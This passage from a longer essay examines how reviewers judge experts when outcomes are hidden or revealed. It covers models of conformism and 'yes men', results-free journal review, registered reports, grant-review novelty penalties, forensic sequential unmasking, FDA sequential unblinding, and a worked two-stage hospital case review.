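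Letting the judge see results can leave the organization worse off even when it makes experts follow their evidence. *Costly transparency* (Fox and Van Weelden, 2012) shows that this can happen when some mistakes do more harm than others. Suppose the conventional choice in the worked example is a standard treatment, and wrongly departing from it does twice as much harm as wrongly sticking to it. When experts follow their evidence, they wrongly depart from the standard treatment in 17.5% of cases and wrongly stick to it in 7.5%, so the average harm is 2 × 0.175 + 0.075 = 0.425. If they always gave the standard treatment, it would be 0.30. Experts who expect the judge to see results are right more often, but their patients suffer more harm. Patients here would be better off if the judge didn't see results, because experts would then always give the standard treatment.

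This argument holds only if experts care about appearing accurate rather than about how much harm their mistakes do. Garcia-Martinez (2013), in *The Perverse Incentive of Knowing the Truth*, makes the same point about mistakes that do unequal harm when comparing that model with earlier work. Fox and Van Weelden also show that when one state is sufficiently likely from the start, the judge should see either the action or the consequence, depending on how much harm each mistake does, but never both. Prat's complementarity result therefore concerns whether experts follow their evidence, and it does not settle what a judge should see when some mistakes do more harm than others.

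García-Martínez describes a different problem, in which experts also worry about looking biased. Suppose some advisers oppose financial regulation whatever the evidence. An honest adviser whose evidence is against regulation can say so and risk looking like one of them, or recommend regulation and prove they are not. For some combinations of how common biased advisers are and how accurate the evidence is, the honest adviser sometimes gives the correct advice when nobody will see the consequences, but never gives it when everybody will see them. Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez (2023), in *Reputation and perverse transparency under two concerns*, work out exactly when this happens. The problem arises only if the judge suspects bias in a known direction.

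Editors accept Registered Reports without seeing the results, but the results still become public. Lukyanov (2025), in *Reputation, Risk, and Visibility*, predicts that this format makes well-known researchers less cautious. Under ordinary review, a failed study may go unpublished and earn its author no recognition. If it is published as a Registered Report, the author keeps a somewhat reduced reputation, and this protection is worth more to researchers with more reputation to lose. The prediction holds when safe projects reveal nothing about the researcher and the value of a reputation rises in proportion to its level. It does not cover the incentive to propose studies that editors will find conventional, which encourages caution.

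### Agreeing with the boss

In Prat's model, experts imitate able people in general. Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) considers workers who imitate one person, their supervisor. *Why Yes Men*, on Overcoming Bias, explains the model plainly. A boss has a rough estimate of a number, such as the best value for a design parameter, and wants a better one. An employee can produce a more accurate estimate by working harder. If nobody will ever learn the true number, the boss can check the employee's work only by comparing the two estimates, and so has to pay more when they are close.

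The employee also has some idea of what the boss thinks. An engineer whose tests suggest 100, but who has heard the boss mention 80, does best to report something in between. The boss then receives the test results mixed with an opinion the boss already had. Prendergast shows that a firm may do better to drop incentive pay altogether, which removes employees' reason to distort their reports along with their reason to work hard.

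Hiding outcomes allows this problem to arise, because a reviewer who never learns whether a decision worked has little to compare it with except their own opinion. But the worker must also have some idea of that opinion. If the bank assigned files to reviewers at random and officers could not guess their views, officers would have no incentive to flatter a particular reviewer. Random assignment would not stop the conformism in Prat's model, because officers would still know which decisions reviewers in general associate with able people.

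### Reasons that outsiders can follow

*Transparency is Surveillance* (Nguyen, 2022) is about experts who have to explain themselves to people who know less than they do. Nguyen starts from a 2002 warning by the philosopher Onora O'Neill that people whose words will become public may "massage the truth." Experts expect outsiders to misunderstand their real reasons, so they invent different ones for the public.

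Nguyen thinks the effect can be worse when experts cannot deceive their overseers, or sincerely accept that they should be able to justify everything they do. These experts stop acting on reasons that outsiders cannot follow. An experienced teacher may sense that a class is becoming more curious, but cannot prove it to a state legislature that looks at graduation rates and graduates' incomes. If the legislature's approval matters enough, the teacher starts working toward what it can measure, and the public loses the use of the expert knowledge it hired the teacher for.

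For example, Charity Navigator for years rated charities mainly by the share of donations that reached the people they were meant to help. This pushed charities to cut spending on staff and administration, even when the cuts made them less effective. The measure seems sensible to a donor, and Nguyen admits to having relied on it.

In Prat's model, experts know what their evidence supports but choose not to act on it. Nguyen's argument goes further, because the experts may stop using their judgment altogether. It assumes that judges know less than the experts, that the experts cannot explain their reasons in terms the judges would accept, and that the judges' approval matters to the experts, so it is weaker when the judges are specialists in the same field. Showing judges the outcome helps only if they can recognize a good one. The legislature sees outcomes, but not the ones the teacher cares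 about most.

Nguyen's cases illustrate the argument but do not measure how often experts replace good reasons with presentable ones, or how much harm this does. Nguyen also accepts that making experts explain themselves exposes corruption and prejudice, which are hidden in the same intuitive judgments as expertise, and calls transparency "powerful, but rough medicine." Transparency is worth using when the stakes are high and corruption is likely.

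*The wrong kind of information* (2023) formally models a similar problem. Its decision makers have some information that a court could verify and some that it could not. Honest decision makers want to carry out only worthwhile projects, while biased ones want to carry out any project. If a project causes harm, the court uses the verifiable information to judge how likely it is that the decision maker was biased. The threat of punishment deters bad projects, but it also discourages honest people from acting on what they cannot prove. Better unverifiable information always makes decisions more efficient overall, but better verifiable information can make them less efficient. Unlike a blind reviewer, this court knows that harm occurred, and it never sees projects that turn out well. If the result carries over to the bank, a more detailed credit file could make officers less willing to approve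 a loan based on an interview.

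## What studies of reviewers and accountability show

In Prat's model, experts ignore private evidence and make the safe choice when a judge will see their choices but not the results. To detect this in practice, a researcher would have to know what evidence people ignored, which few organizations record. Most studies instead examine what reviewers favor when they can't see results, or how people perform when they are held accountable for their reasoning, their results or both.

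### Results-free review at a political science journal

Findley, Jensen and colleagues (2016), in *Can Results-Free Review Reduce Publication Bias?*, describe an issue of *Comparative Political Studies* that they guest-edited. They invited papers without results, either plans for research not yet carried out or finished papers with the findings removed. The journal promised to publish every paper it accepted, whatever the findings, as long as the authors followed their plans.

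It received 19 submissions. One author withdrew, and the editors rejected eight papers without review, sent the other ten to reviewers, and accepted three of those. Some of the harms they had feared did not appear. Only 37% of the reviewers they approached declined, compared with the journal's usual 47%, and the journal's permanent editors thought the reviews were better than average. Some authors listed so many hypotheses that one was likely to succeed, but reviewers noticed and objected. Reviewers also paid close attention to theory and to whether authors knew enough about the country they planned to study.

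Null results caused reviewers more difficulty. They repeatedly asked whether anyone would learn something if the hypothesis failed, and they thought not for many of the rejected papers and one of the accepted ones. Sometimes they found the theory implausible from the start and saw little point in refuting it. Sometimes a simpler explanation was already available. Sometimes the proposed experiment was so far removed from the theory that a null result would only show that the experiment was a poor test.

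Findley and colleagues expect authors to adapt to such reviewers by asking smaller questions. An author could test two established theories against each other, for instance, or take the next step in a familiar line of research. A new theory that challenges accepted views would be harder to publish. They predict "a lot more normal science", using the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's term for work within an accepted framework. The four guest editors disagreed about whether this would be bad. Some thought political science needed more patient testing of existing theories, while others thought the change would discourage the most ambitious scholars.

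The prediction resembles conformism but has a different mechanism. In Prat's model, experts hide private evidence to appear competent. Here, authors could include all their evidence in the paper and still be rejected, because the reviewers think the hypothesis is probably false and would not value confirmation of that.

The format also attracted a narrow range of methods. Most submissions were survey or field experiments, the rest were statistical studies, and none was qualitative. The guest editors may not have reached enough qualitative researchers, and the journal was known for quantitative work. But they also suspect that the format itself conflicts with qualitative research, because someone who studies a single revolution in depth often forms the hypothesis while reading the archives and can't describe the study without describing what it found. Jacobs (2019) likewise observes that research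 on publication bias and its remedies has been "methodologically bounded".

On the political science blog The Monkey Cage, the guest editors said that making results-free review mandatory would probably make social science more uniform, though they supported it as an option. The journal's permanent editors were more critical, arguing that the value of much influential research depends on how far its results challenge earlier findings. They said they were "not likely to repeat" the experiment.

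One research team described a different cost. It had planned an experiment in the United Arab Emirates on whether images of a ruler increase support for the regime. The researchers called acceptance in advance "liberating" but said it also made them stick to the plan after they had thought of possible improvements. They found no effect, and the journal published the paper as promised. According to Retraction Watch's *We're blinded by positive results. So what if we removed them?*, another of the three papers had partly null results.

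Findley and colleagues acknowledge that they had no comparison group, because nobody reviewed the same papers with the results included. Their account is good evidence of what reviewers asked for, but weaker evidence of how authors would change their research, which four editors predicted from 19 submissions.

### How reviewers rate registered reports

If blind acceptance favored dull questions, published registered reports might look less original than ordinary papers. The Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021) describes a test of this by Soderberg, Errington and colleagues, with 353 reviewers, 29 registered reports and 57 ordinary papers. Half of the ordinary papers had the same lead authors as the registered reports, and the other half covered similar topics and appeared in the same journals at around the same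 time.

Each reviewer rated one registered report and one matching paper, in random order. For each, they first read the introduction and methods of the last study and rated it on eight criteria, including rigor, the novelty of the question and how important the research would be whatever it found. They then read the results and discussion and gave seven more ratings. Finally, they read the title and abstract and gave four more.

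Registered reports scored higher on average on all 19 criteria, and substantially higher on the rigor of the methods and analysis and on overall quality. They scored only slightly higher on novelty, and the margin of uncertainty ran from a modest advantage to a slight disadvantage. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* summarizes this as no difference in novelty or creativity, and the Association for Psychological Science relays a similar report from the magazine *Science*. The data are consistent with no difference, but also with a small loss of novelty.

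These ratings count against the idea that registered reports are much duller than the papers published alongside them. They don't test what Findley and colleagues predicted, because the sample contains only published papers and so leaves out bold proposals that reviewers rejected or authors never submitted. Authors also chose which of their projects to send as registered reports. The researchers call the evidence preliminary and ask for a randomized trial.

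Registered reports contain many more null results than ordinary papers. *An Excess of Positive Results* compared 71 registered reports with a random sample of 152 ordinary psychology papers that tested hypotheses. The main result was negative in 56% of the registered reports and 4% of the ordinary papers, according to *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*. Researchers who use the format evidently don't limit themselves to hypotheses that are sure to succeed. But this doesn't show that they are adventurous, since they may have chosen the format for claims they already doubted, and a similar number of failures in ordinary research may have gone unpublished.

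Randomized evidence may come from the Center for Open Science's *The Registered Revisions Project*, which is testing a related policy in trials at several journals. Under this policy, when reviewers request extra work, editors judge the plan for that work before anyone knows its results.

### The Daryl Bem problem

In 2011 the psychologist Daryl Bem published experiments that seemed to show extrasensory perception. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *Pre-results review*, uses the case to raise a problem for results-blind journals. Suppose a researcher proposes a carefully designed test of extrasensory perception, but no credible theory predicts an effect. If a journal accepts the proposal because of its methods, it will have no reason to refuse equally careful tests of spoon bending and perpetual motion, and will fill up with null results. If it rejects the proposal and the experiment then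 succeeds, it will have turned away a great discovery.

Gelman thinks a results-blind journal should reject the proposed experiment. The researcher can still run it and send a positive result to a journal that considers results. Another laboratory could then cite that result when asking a results-blind journal to accept a second test. Gelman therefore proposes that results-blind journals ask for "methods and theory or strong empirical evidence", instead of methods and theory alone. Gelman thinks Bem's actual paper would not qualify as strong evidence because its analysis left too much room to search for a positive result.

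This solution depends on some journals continuing to consider results. If every journal ignored results, the first successful experiment could not be published, and the second laboratory might never hear of it. The theory requirement is also a weak filter. In a reply to a reader, Gelman concedes that researchers in fields such as evolutionary psychology and economics can find a theoretical justification for almost any claim.

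The dilemma arises because deciding whether to publish a study means judging both whether it was well made and whether it deserves readers' time. A reviewer can usually assess the design without the results, but whether a finding deserves attention depends on what it is. A well-made experiment that fails to find extrasensory perception confirms what most readers already believed, while a positive result from the same experiment would be worth reading about. Preferring to read about the positive result is not outcome bias, as long as nobody takes that result as evidence that the experiment was better designed.

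A very implausible result may be a sign of a hidden flaw in the study, so the two judgments are not completely separate. Kasy (2021) distinguishes three aims a journal might have. If the aim is for readers to be able to trust standard statistics, the journal should not select papers by their findings. If the aim is to inform decisions, it has reason to favor surprising findings. If the aim is to avoid printing errors when the quality of the studies is uncertain, it has reason to favor unsurprising ones.

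### When the best publication rule depends on results

Frankel and Kasy (2022), in *Which Findings Should Be Published?*, work out what a journal should publish if its aim is to inform decisions. They accept that publishing everything would be best if attention were unlimited. In their model, publication has a cost *c*, which can stand for the attention a paper takes from others. The journal is best thought of as a prominent one with limited space.

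The public wants to match a policy to an unknown quantity *θ*, such as the effect of a training program on earnings. Before the study, everyone's beliefs about *θ* follow a normal distribution with mean *μ*₀ and standard deviation *σ*₀. The study gives an estimate *X* with standard error *S*. The public's loss is the square of the distance between its policy and *θ*, so the benefit of publishing is the square of how far the study moves the public's best estimate. The journal should publish if and only if

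|*X* − *μ*₀| ≥ (1 + *S*²/*σ*₀²) √*c*.

A result close to what people already expected fails this test, because they would choose nearly the same policy without reading it. The test compares the result with that expectation, which need not be zero, and the cutoff comes from costs and benefits instead of a conventional level of statistical significance.

A journal that can't use results can select studies only by their precision. It should publish a study if the average benefit, *σ*₀⁴/(*S*² + *σ*₀²), is at least *c*.

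Suppose people's best estimate of the training program's effect on yearly earnings is zero, with a standard deviation of $1,000, and a study will measure the effect with a standard error of $1,000. The public's best estimate will then move to halfway between zero and the study's result. Suppose a paper is worth publishing only if it moves that estimate by at least $775, so that *c* is about 600,000 in squared dollars. A journal that sees results should publish estimates above $1,550 or below −$1,550, which will be about 27% of such studies. A blind journal has to accept or reject them all. The average benefit of publishing them is 500,000, which is less than *c*, so it should reject them all, including the 27% worth publishing.

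This is a general form of the Bem problem. A judge who can't see results can value long shots only at their average worth, while one who can see them can pick out the few that succeed. This disadvantage would exist even if every author were honest and no reviewer were biased.

Selecting by results also has a serious drawback. Frankel and Kasy prove that published estimates are unbiased, whatever the true effect, if and only if the chance of publication doesn't depend on the estimate. If the true effect is zero and a journal publishes only results that differ from zero at the 5% level, none of the 95% confidence intervals it publishes will contain the true effect. Readers who know the publication rule could correct for this, but most readers accept published numbers without adjusting them.

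Null results are also more valuable when further studies are coming. In a version of the model with a second period, publishing a precise null result helps keep the public from overreacting to a noisy study later. The benefit is largest when the later study is moderately precise, because a very precise study would settle the question anyway and a very imprecise one would not change anyone's mind.

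Frankel and Kasy's main model takes the supply of studies as given. Jagadeesan and Viviano (2025), in *Publication Design with Incentives in Mind*, add researchers who choose how to do a study and can shade its results, though shading leaves them worse off the larger the distortion, publication aside. If a journal publishes every result above a cutoff, researchers who fall just short will push their numbers over it. Judging studies by their design alone removes this temptation, but they show that it is still not the best rule, because it uses up readers' attention on findings that would not change any decision. The best rule in their model raises the cutoff for certain publication and gives results just below it a chance of being published, set so that researchers gain nothing by exaggerating. This rule still allows some slight manipulation.

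Their model also gives a reason to print some dull results. Researchers will pay for an expensive experiment only if publication is likely enough. A journal that wants such experiments may therefore have to publish some whose findings alone would not justify it. If the experiments are expensive enough, the journal does better to accept cheaper, less accurate studies. Both papers assume that someone can say how much a finding would improve decisions, which is much harder for a theory of revolutions than for a study of a training program.

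### How grant reviewers treat novelty

Grant reviewers have to judge research before any result exists. For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues ran an experiment inside a real competition for ideas on endocrine disease at an American medical school. They recruited 142 of the school's researchers and randomly assigned each one 15 of the 150 proposals, which produced 2,130 scores. Reviewers scored each proposal from 1 to 10 for its likely impact on patients, care or research, without knowing who had written it or who else was reviewing it.

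To measure novelty, the researchers had a librarian tag each proposal with standard medical subject terms. They then calculated what share of the possible pairs of those terms had never appeared together in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. They counted proposals with a higher share as more novel.

In a linear model, going from the least to the most novel proposal lowered the predicted score by 2.67 points (standard error 0.64), about as much as the standard deviation of all the scores. The estimate comes from 689 scores of proposals from within the university, for which the researchers could control for the author's publications and citations, the subject, the length and other features. However, scores rose with novelty among the less novel proposals, and the penalty came mostly from the most novel fifth, so reviewers seem to have liked some originality but not a lot.

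Reviewers were also harsher on work they knew well. The reviewer whose expertise was furthest from a proposal scored it 0.86 points higher than the reviewer whose expertise was closest, after controls for each reviewer and each proposal. The researchers assigned reviewers at random, so this difference is causal. They think experts see more of a proposal's weaknesses. They could not assign novelty at random, and they say they can't rule out that very novel proposals really have worse prospects.

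Discussion among reviewers may make them even more cautious. In 2022 Lane and colleagues reported two field experiments in which 369 reviewers judged 97 grant proposals. After giving a score, each reviewer saw scores from others, which the researchers had varied to be higher or lower than the reviewer's own. Reviewers lowered their scores more after seeing lower ones than they raised them after seeing higher ones, and those who saw lower scores looked harder for weaknesses. A panel that shares its scores may therefore favor proposals with no obvious flaw over proposals with a large possible benefit. The asymmetry could still be partly reasonable, since one serious flaw can make a project fail whatever its merits.

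### Telling a bias from a correct discount

Low scores for novel proposals are a bias only if those proposals would do better than their scores imply. A funder could test this by giving grants to a random sample of proposals, including some with low scores, and following them long enough to see what they achieved. The people judging the achievements should not know the original scores. If novel proposals did better on average than conventional ones with the same score, reviewers had marked them down too far, whereas equal results would mean that reviewers had discounted novelty correctly.

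Comparing only the proposals that won grants in the usual way would be less informative. A novel proposal that wins despite a penalty must have impressed reviewers in other ways, so novel winners could outperform conventional winners on average even if the penalty were fair. Comparing proposals with equal scores partly avoids this problem, but a funder that supports only high scorers learns nothing about the novel proposals that reviewers marked down most.

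The test would also have to be large. If 10% of novel proposals led to a major advance and 5% of conventional ones did, a funder would need more than 400 proposals of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Boudreau and colleagues had 150 proposals in total, and designed their study so they would not need to observe the proposals' true quality.

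None of the grant experiments described here carries out such a test. Boudreau (2026), in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, reviews 52 experiments on peer review published through 2025 and reports that they do not observe true scientific quality, so they lack a benchmark for measuring bias. Reviewers appear fairly reliable at filtering out unacceptable work but much less reliable at ranking the good work that remains, and many reforms have changed how reviewers behave without much effect on their verdicts. Boudreau does not conclude from this that peer review is broken.

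A reviewer can judge a project's risk accurately and still be more cautious than the funder needs to be. Suppose a conventional project is certain to produce a benefit of 10, and a novel one has a 10% chance of producing 100 and otherwise produces nothing. Both have an expected benefit of 10. A reviewer who marks the novel project down because it will probably fail is right about the odds, but a funder that makes 100 such grants can expect about ten successes and the same total benefit as from 100 conventional ones.

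If the funder can look at early results before paying in full, it should prefer the novel projects. Suppose a pilot costs a tenth of a grant and reveals whether the project will succeed. Running 100 pilots and completing the ten or so projects that would succeed would cost about as much as 19 full grants, for the same benefit as 100 conventional projects. The competition that Boudreau and colleagues studied led to seed grants, meant to produce preliminary data for larger applications, so penalizing novelty there could be especially wasteful.

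### Process and outcome accountability

Unlike grant reviewers, managers can often judge the same people many times and see how their decisions turn out. Psychologists call it process accountability when people expect to justify how they reached a decision, and outcome accountability when they expect others to judge them by the result.

In 2017 Chang and colleagues reported a ten-month forecasting tournament in which they randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to answer for their reasoning (process accountability), their accuracy (outcome accountability), both or neither. Forecasters under outcome accountability made better predictions than those under process accountability, and the gap grew over time. But those under process accountability shared their knowledge more effectively, which helped others who read their explanations. Forecasters who answered for both predicted better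 than the process group and shared knowledge better than the outcome group.

This fits the prediction that judging only the process has drawbacks, but conformity may not be the explanation. The forecasters may just have learned more when accuracy was the goal. Forecasting also suits outcome accountability unusually well, because it involves many questions with clear answers.

People who must defend their process have a reason to follow their group's usual practice even where it works badly, a danger that Patil, Tetlock and Mellers called "mindless conformity" in another 2017 paper. The opposite danger, "reckless deviation", arises when people answer only for results and so have a reason to abandon the usual practice even where it works well. A hybrid might limit both dangers, but Prat's model suggests it would do so only if the blind verdict isn't given too much weight. The tournament had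 only one hybrid group, so it can't show how much weight is too much for real forecasters.

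## How two-stage designs record a blind verdict before the result is shown

A review can use both a blind verdict and the result if the verdict comes first. In staged unblinding, an organizer shows a judge information in a fixed order, and the judge records a judgment before each new release. When the judge is reviewing a decision and sees its outcome last, the judgment recorded just before the outcome is a locked verdict, which stays on record even if the judge later changes their mind.

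The order matters because a fact can be irrelevant to one question and essential to the next. The US National Commission on Forensic Science's *Ensuring That Forensic Analysis Is Based Upon Task-Relevant Information* gives the example of a DNA analyst who must first work out which genetic profiles are present in a crime scene sample, and then whether a suspect could have contributed one of them. The analyst needs the suspect's profile for the second task, but it has no bearing on the first, and seeing it too early may lead the analyst to read an ambiguous sample in a way that fits it.

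The Commission also defines relevance formally. Let *E* be the features of the evidence, such as a fingerprint from the scene and the suspect's own prints. Let *P* be the proposition that the suspect left the print, and *NP* the proposition that someone else did. Information is relevant to the examiner's task if it helps estimate *p*(*E*|*P*) or *p*(*E*|*NP*), the probability of those features under each proposition. For example, it helps to know that the print came from a curved surface, because curvature distorts prints. A confession by the suspect makes *P* more likely but does not help estimate either probability, so it is a matter for the police and the jury.

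When a decision like the bank's loan is reviewed, the outcome is irrelevant to whether someone reasoned well from the file, but it can be evidence that the file is incomplete. A reviewer who followed Bayes' rule exactly would reach 0.48 for the defaulted loan whether they saw the file or the outcome first. Staging is meant for reviewers who can't follow the rule exactly, and it also records how much the outcome changed their judgment.

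### Forensic laboratories

After a train bombing in Madrid, senior FBI examiners wrongly declared with "100%" certainty that a fingerprint linked to the attack belonged to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. In *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions*, Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues (2022) describe how the examiners studied Mayfield's prints alongside the print from the scene without first analyzing each on its own. An official inquiry concluded that this probably encouraged circular reasoning, in which features of the suspect's print guide what an examiner sees in the evidence.

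Krane, Ford and colleagues (2008), in *Sequential Unmasking*, proposed a procedure to prevent such reasoning in DNA work. A case manager, who knows the facts of the case, decides what to test and controls what the analyst sees. The work then proceeds in four steps:

1. The analyst works out which alleles (genetic variants) each crime-scene sample contains, how many people contributed to it, and how likely it is that the test missed some alleles. The analyst then writes down which alleles would include or exclude a person as a contributor.
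2. The case manager releases the profiles of people whose DNA should be there anyway, such as the victim of a sexual assault. The analyst works out what the remaining DNA shows and updates the written list.
3. The analyst calculates how common people who fit the list are in the relevant populations.
4. The case manager releases the suspects' profiles, and the analyst checks them against the list.

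The calculation comes before the suspects' profiles because if an analyst decides which faint signals are real after seeing a suspect's profile, the suspect will seem to match a rarer pattern than the evidence supports.

Jeffrey Wells, a biologist, agreed with the principle but objected that nobody knew how often this bias occurred in DNA analysis, so laboratories could not tell whether the procedure had helped. Krane and colleagues replied that it would be foolish to assume there was no problem until someone had done the research. Another commentator, Brent Ostrum, then checked the studies that Krane's group had cited and found that several had tested only students.

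Under the 2008 procedure, analysts could change their first analysis as much as they liked after seeing the reference samples, as long as they documented the changes. Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, thought this too permissive, because documentation shows that an analyst changed something but does not prevent the change from being biased. A complete ban would be too strict, because a reference sample can alert an examiner to a genuine oversight. Their version, linear sequential unmasking, therefore limits revisions, and they suggest three ways to do so.

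A laboratory could cap the share of the analysis that an examiner may change, but the cap would apply equally to good and bad changes. It could instead let examiners add to the first analysis but not delete from it. They could then no longer drop a feature that does not fit the suspect, but they could still wrongly add one that does. The most developed suggestion makes the rules for revision depend on the examiner's confidence. Examiners record how sure they are of each judgment, perhaps with green for certain and red for questionable. They can revise tentative judgments fairly easily, but changing a confident one might require a blind review by another examiner or be forbidden. If the first analysis contains many uncertain judgments, several examiners can assess the evidence independently and agree on a reading before anyone sees the reference sample.

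Bayes' rule gives a reason to treat confident judgments differently from tentative ones. In the loan example, a reviewer who was 60% sure that the decision was sound should drop to about 38% after a default, but one who was 95% sure should drop only to about 88%. If the more confident reviewer instead declares the decision unsound, the default alone cannot account for the change, and the reviewer should have to explain what else led to it. This requirement tempts reviewers to record low confidence in everything so that they can revise freely. A laboratory could discourage this by checking, on test samples with known answers, whether examiners' "uncertain" judgments are wrong more often than their "certain" ones.

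In 2021 Dror and Kukucka extended the method to work that involves no comparison with a reference sample, such as autopsies and crime-scene investigation. Their version is also meant to reduce inconsistency. Quigley-McBride and colleagues cite a study in which fingerprint experts who examined the same prints twice reached a different conclusion 10% of the time. Examiners or their laboratories decide in advance what information to use, and in what order, based on how biasing, objective and relevant it is. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* says experts should begin with whatever is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. A pathologist, for instance, examines the body before reading about the circumstances of the death.

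Quigley-McBride and colleagues turned this into a worksheet. The user names a piece of information and its source, rates it from 1 to 5 on each property, and describes how to limit any harmful influence. In their ratings, a sample from the crime scene scores 1 for both biasing power and irrelevance. The suspect's reference sample is just as relevant but scores 4 for biasing power, so it comes later. A confession scores 5 on both, and the examiner should never see it. CSAFE's *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (2025), a summary from the research center that funded the work, adds that such records could help jurors judge how reliable an expert's testimony is.

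The three properties sometimes favor different orders for revealing information. In identifying air-crash victims, the subject of *Operation makalu air crash*, the materials in a person's fillings are essential and should come before a history of gum disease. But a distinctive feature from the dental records, such as a gap between the front teeth, can bias the examination of a body. The more relevant the feature, the more the examiner will eventually need it, and the more it can bias the examination if revealed early. Crime scenes are harder still because investigators may need some information before they arrive, and *Decision-making at the crime scene* finds it unclear how to apply the method there.

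These forensic procedures hide reference samples and other context, not outcomes. *Biased and Biasing* points out that the justice system rarely learns the truth in the way an airline learns of a crash. The procedures show how to order information and limit revisions, but evidence about them applies to outcome bias only by analogy. That evidence is also mixed. Oberlader and Verschuere (2025), in *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy*, report that delaying irrelevant facts did not reduce their influence on 308 lay participants, although the expanded method would have left such facts out altogether.

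### Readers of medical images

Companies that develop contrast agents and radioactive tracers, which make tumors and other features easier to see on scans, have to show that doctors can interpret the images correctly. A doctor who knows that a biopsy found cancer may see a tumor in an ambiguous patch. The US FDA's *Developing Medical Imaging Drug and Biological Products* (2004), a nonbinding guidance, therefore describes a procedure called sequential unblinding, which typically has three steps.

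In the first step, a reader interprets the image without knowing the patient's history, test results, diagnosis or outcome and, as far as possible, without knowing which agent produced the image. The staff lock this reading in a dataset so that nobody can alter it later in response to new information or comments from other readers, the investigators or the company. In the second step, the reader receives some of the patient's history or laboratory results, but not the diagnosis or outcome, and interprets the image again. The staff lock that reading too. In the third step, they compare both readings with the truth standard (the best available evidence of the patient's real condition) or with the final diagnosis or outcome.

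Suppose readers classify 70 of 100 masses correctly from the images alone and 85 correctly once they know the patients' histories. The company then knows how well doctors can use the images with and without the histories, which helps show when in a diagnosis they should use the agent.

The FDA recommends that the trial plan state a hypothesis for each step and name the reading that will count as the main test of the agent. Without such a plan, a company could wait for the results and then emphasize whichever reading made its product look better. The FDA also recommends using several independent readers, showing them the images in random order, and giving them the same kinds of information about every patient. Readers may agree on a joint interpretation only after locking their own, and the joint one should not be the main test.

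This procedure hides an outcome and is stricter than the forensic one. A reader who changes their mind after seeing the patient's history makes a second entry without altering the first, and no reader can reinterpret an image after learning the outcome. But the readers are judging what is wrong with a patient, not whether someone made a good decision, so the procedure guards mainly against hindsight. It also relies on a truth standard, such as a biopsy, that can show a reading was wrong. A reviewer of decisions seldom has one, because a patient's death does not show that the decision to treat was wrong.

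### Journals that decide before seeing results

Peer reviewers judge the decisions researchers make when designing a study. In a 1977 experiment by Mahoney, referees read papers with identical introductions and methods but different results. They rated the methods, along with other qualities of the paper, nearly twice as highly when the results were positive as when they were negative. *Preventing the ends from justifying the means* (Button, Bal and colleagues, 2016) describes this experiment and explains how reviewers can excuse a weakness once they know the results. They blame a study's small sample if it finds nothing, but may admire an effect for appearing despite the small sample.

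Tiered review separates the decision to publish from the results. For a registered report, reviewers assess the plan while it can still be improved. The authors run the study and submit the complete paper only after the editors have accepted the plan. In results-free review of a finished study, the editors provisionally accept the paper based on its background and methods. They may then send the results and discussion to reviewers, who check that the authors followed the stated methods and can ask for minor revisions.

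The journal either hides the outcome or decides before there is one, so this design bears directly on outcome bias. It also has the clearest rule of the four designs for when a verdict can be revised. The journal cannot reverse an acceptance because the result is disappointing, but it can if it discovers that the authors did not do what they said they would. The second stage gives reviewers new information about the process, and only that information can count against the paper.

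Results-free review gives weaker protection than registered reports because the authors already know what they found. They can decide which studies to submit, or write a hypothesis to fit a chance result, and the reviewers may never know. Registered reports prevent much of this but can delay a study by several months. Button and colleagues say this delay makes them hard to use for some work, such as undergraduate projects with a fixed timetable.

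### Interpreting a trial before learning which treatment won

Researchers can also mislead themselves when they interpret their results. Suppose one group of patients in a trial improves by five points more than the other. Researchers who hoped the new treatment would do better may call five points an important benefit if it did, and a trivial difference if it did worse.

*Blinded interpretation of study results can feasibly and effectively diminish interpretation bias* (2014) describes two uses of a procedure for preventing this bias. The researchers see the main results for "treatment A" and "treatment B" without knowing which is which. They write two interpretations, one assuming that A is the experimental treatment and one assuming that A is the control. Once they agree to make no further changes, they record their decisions and sign the document. They learn which treatment was A only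 after signing, then choose the interpretation that applies and finish the paper. An outside authority can also review the document before the researchers finalize it.

The procedure hides only part of the outcome, since the researchers know how large the difference is but not which treatment it favors. They are interpreting a result, so the procedure does not test anyone's judgment of a decision. But unlike in the other designs, the researchers commit in advance to what they will conclude from each possible result, which leaves little to argue about after the reveal. A case reviewer can similarly write down, before learning the outcome, what kind of new fact would change the verdict.

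### A two-stage record of a treatment decision

A hospital can take most of what it needs for a two-stage review of a decision from these designs. Suppose a doctor gives a clot-dissolving drug to a 79-year-old woman who has had a stroke, and she dies that night from bleeding in the brain. The drug can restore blood flow, but it can also cause fatal bleeding, and it is usually unsuitable for patients who take blood thinners.

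An organizer who knows the whole case, like the case manager in a forensic laboratory, prepares a file that stops at the moment of treatment. It gives the woman's age, blood pressure, brain scan and time of arrival, and it lists no regular medication. A small department can do this by having two doctors prepare files for each other, as the National Commission on Forensic Science suggests for small laboratories. The organizer should also mix in cases in which the patient survived, in random order. If the hospital reviewed only deaths, reviewers would know from the start that the patient had died.

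The reviewer first judges whether the treatment was a sound decision, given what is in the file. The reviewer writes "sound", puts the probability at 90%, and cites the clear scan, the early arrival and the absence of blood thinners as reasons. Under "what would change this verdict", the reviewer writes "evidence that the doctor knew, or should have known, of a reason not to use the drug". The system then timestamps the entry and locks it.

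The organizer then reveals the death and asks a different question: does the outcome suggest that the file left something out? The reviewer records a new probability before looking any further. Suppose that 5% of suitable patients die of bleeding after receiving the drug, and that 20% do when the decision to give it was unsound. The probability that the decision was sound should then fall to

(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.20) = 0.045 / 0.065 ≈ 0.69.

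The death is a good reason to look for missing information but not to reverse the verdict. Here is how two reviewers might respond to it:

| | Unjustified revision | Justified revision |
|---|---|---|
| Before the outcome | Sound, 90% | Sound, 90% |
| On learning of the death | Sound, 20% | Sound, 70% |
| Reason given | At her age and blood pressure, a bleed was foreseeable | An unlisted blood thinner could explain the bleed; requests all medication notes |
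| New fact | None | A nurse's note: before treatment, the daughter told the doctor that her mother took a blood thinner |
| Result | The verdict "sound" stands, with the attempted revision on file | The second verdict is "unsound", 5%, with the first still on file |

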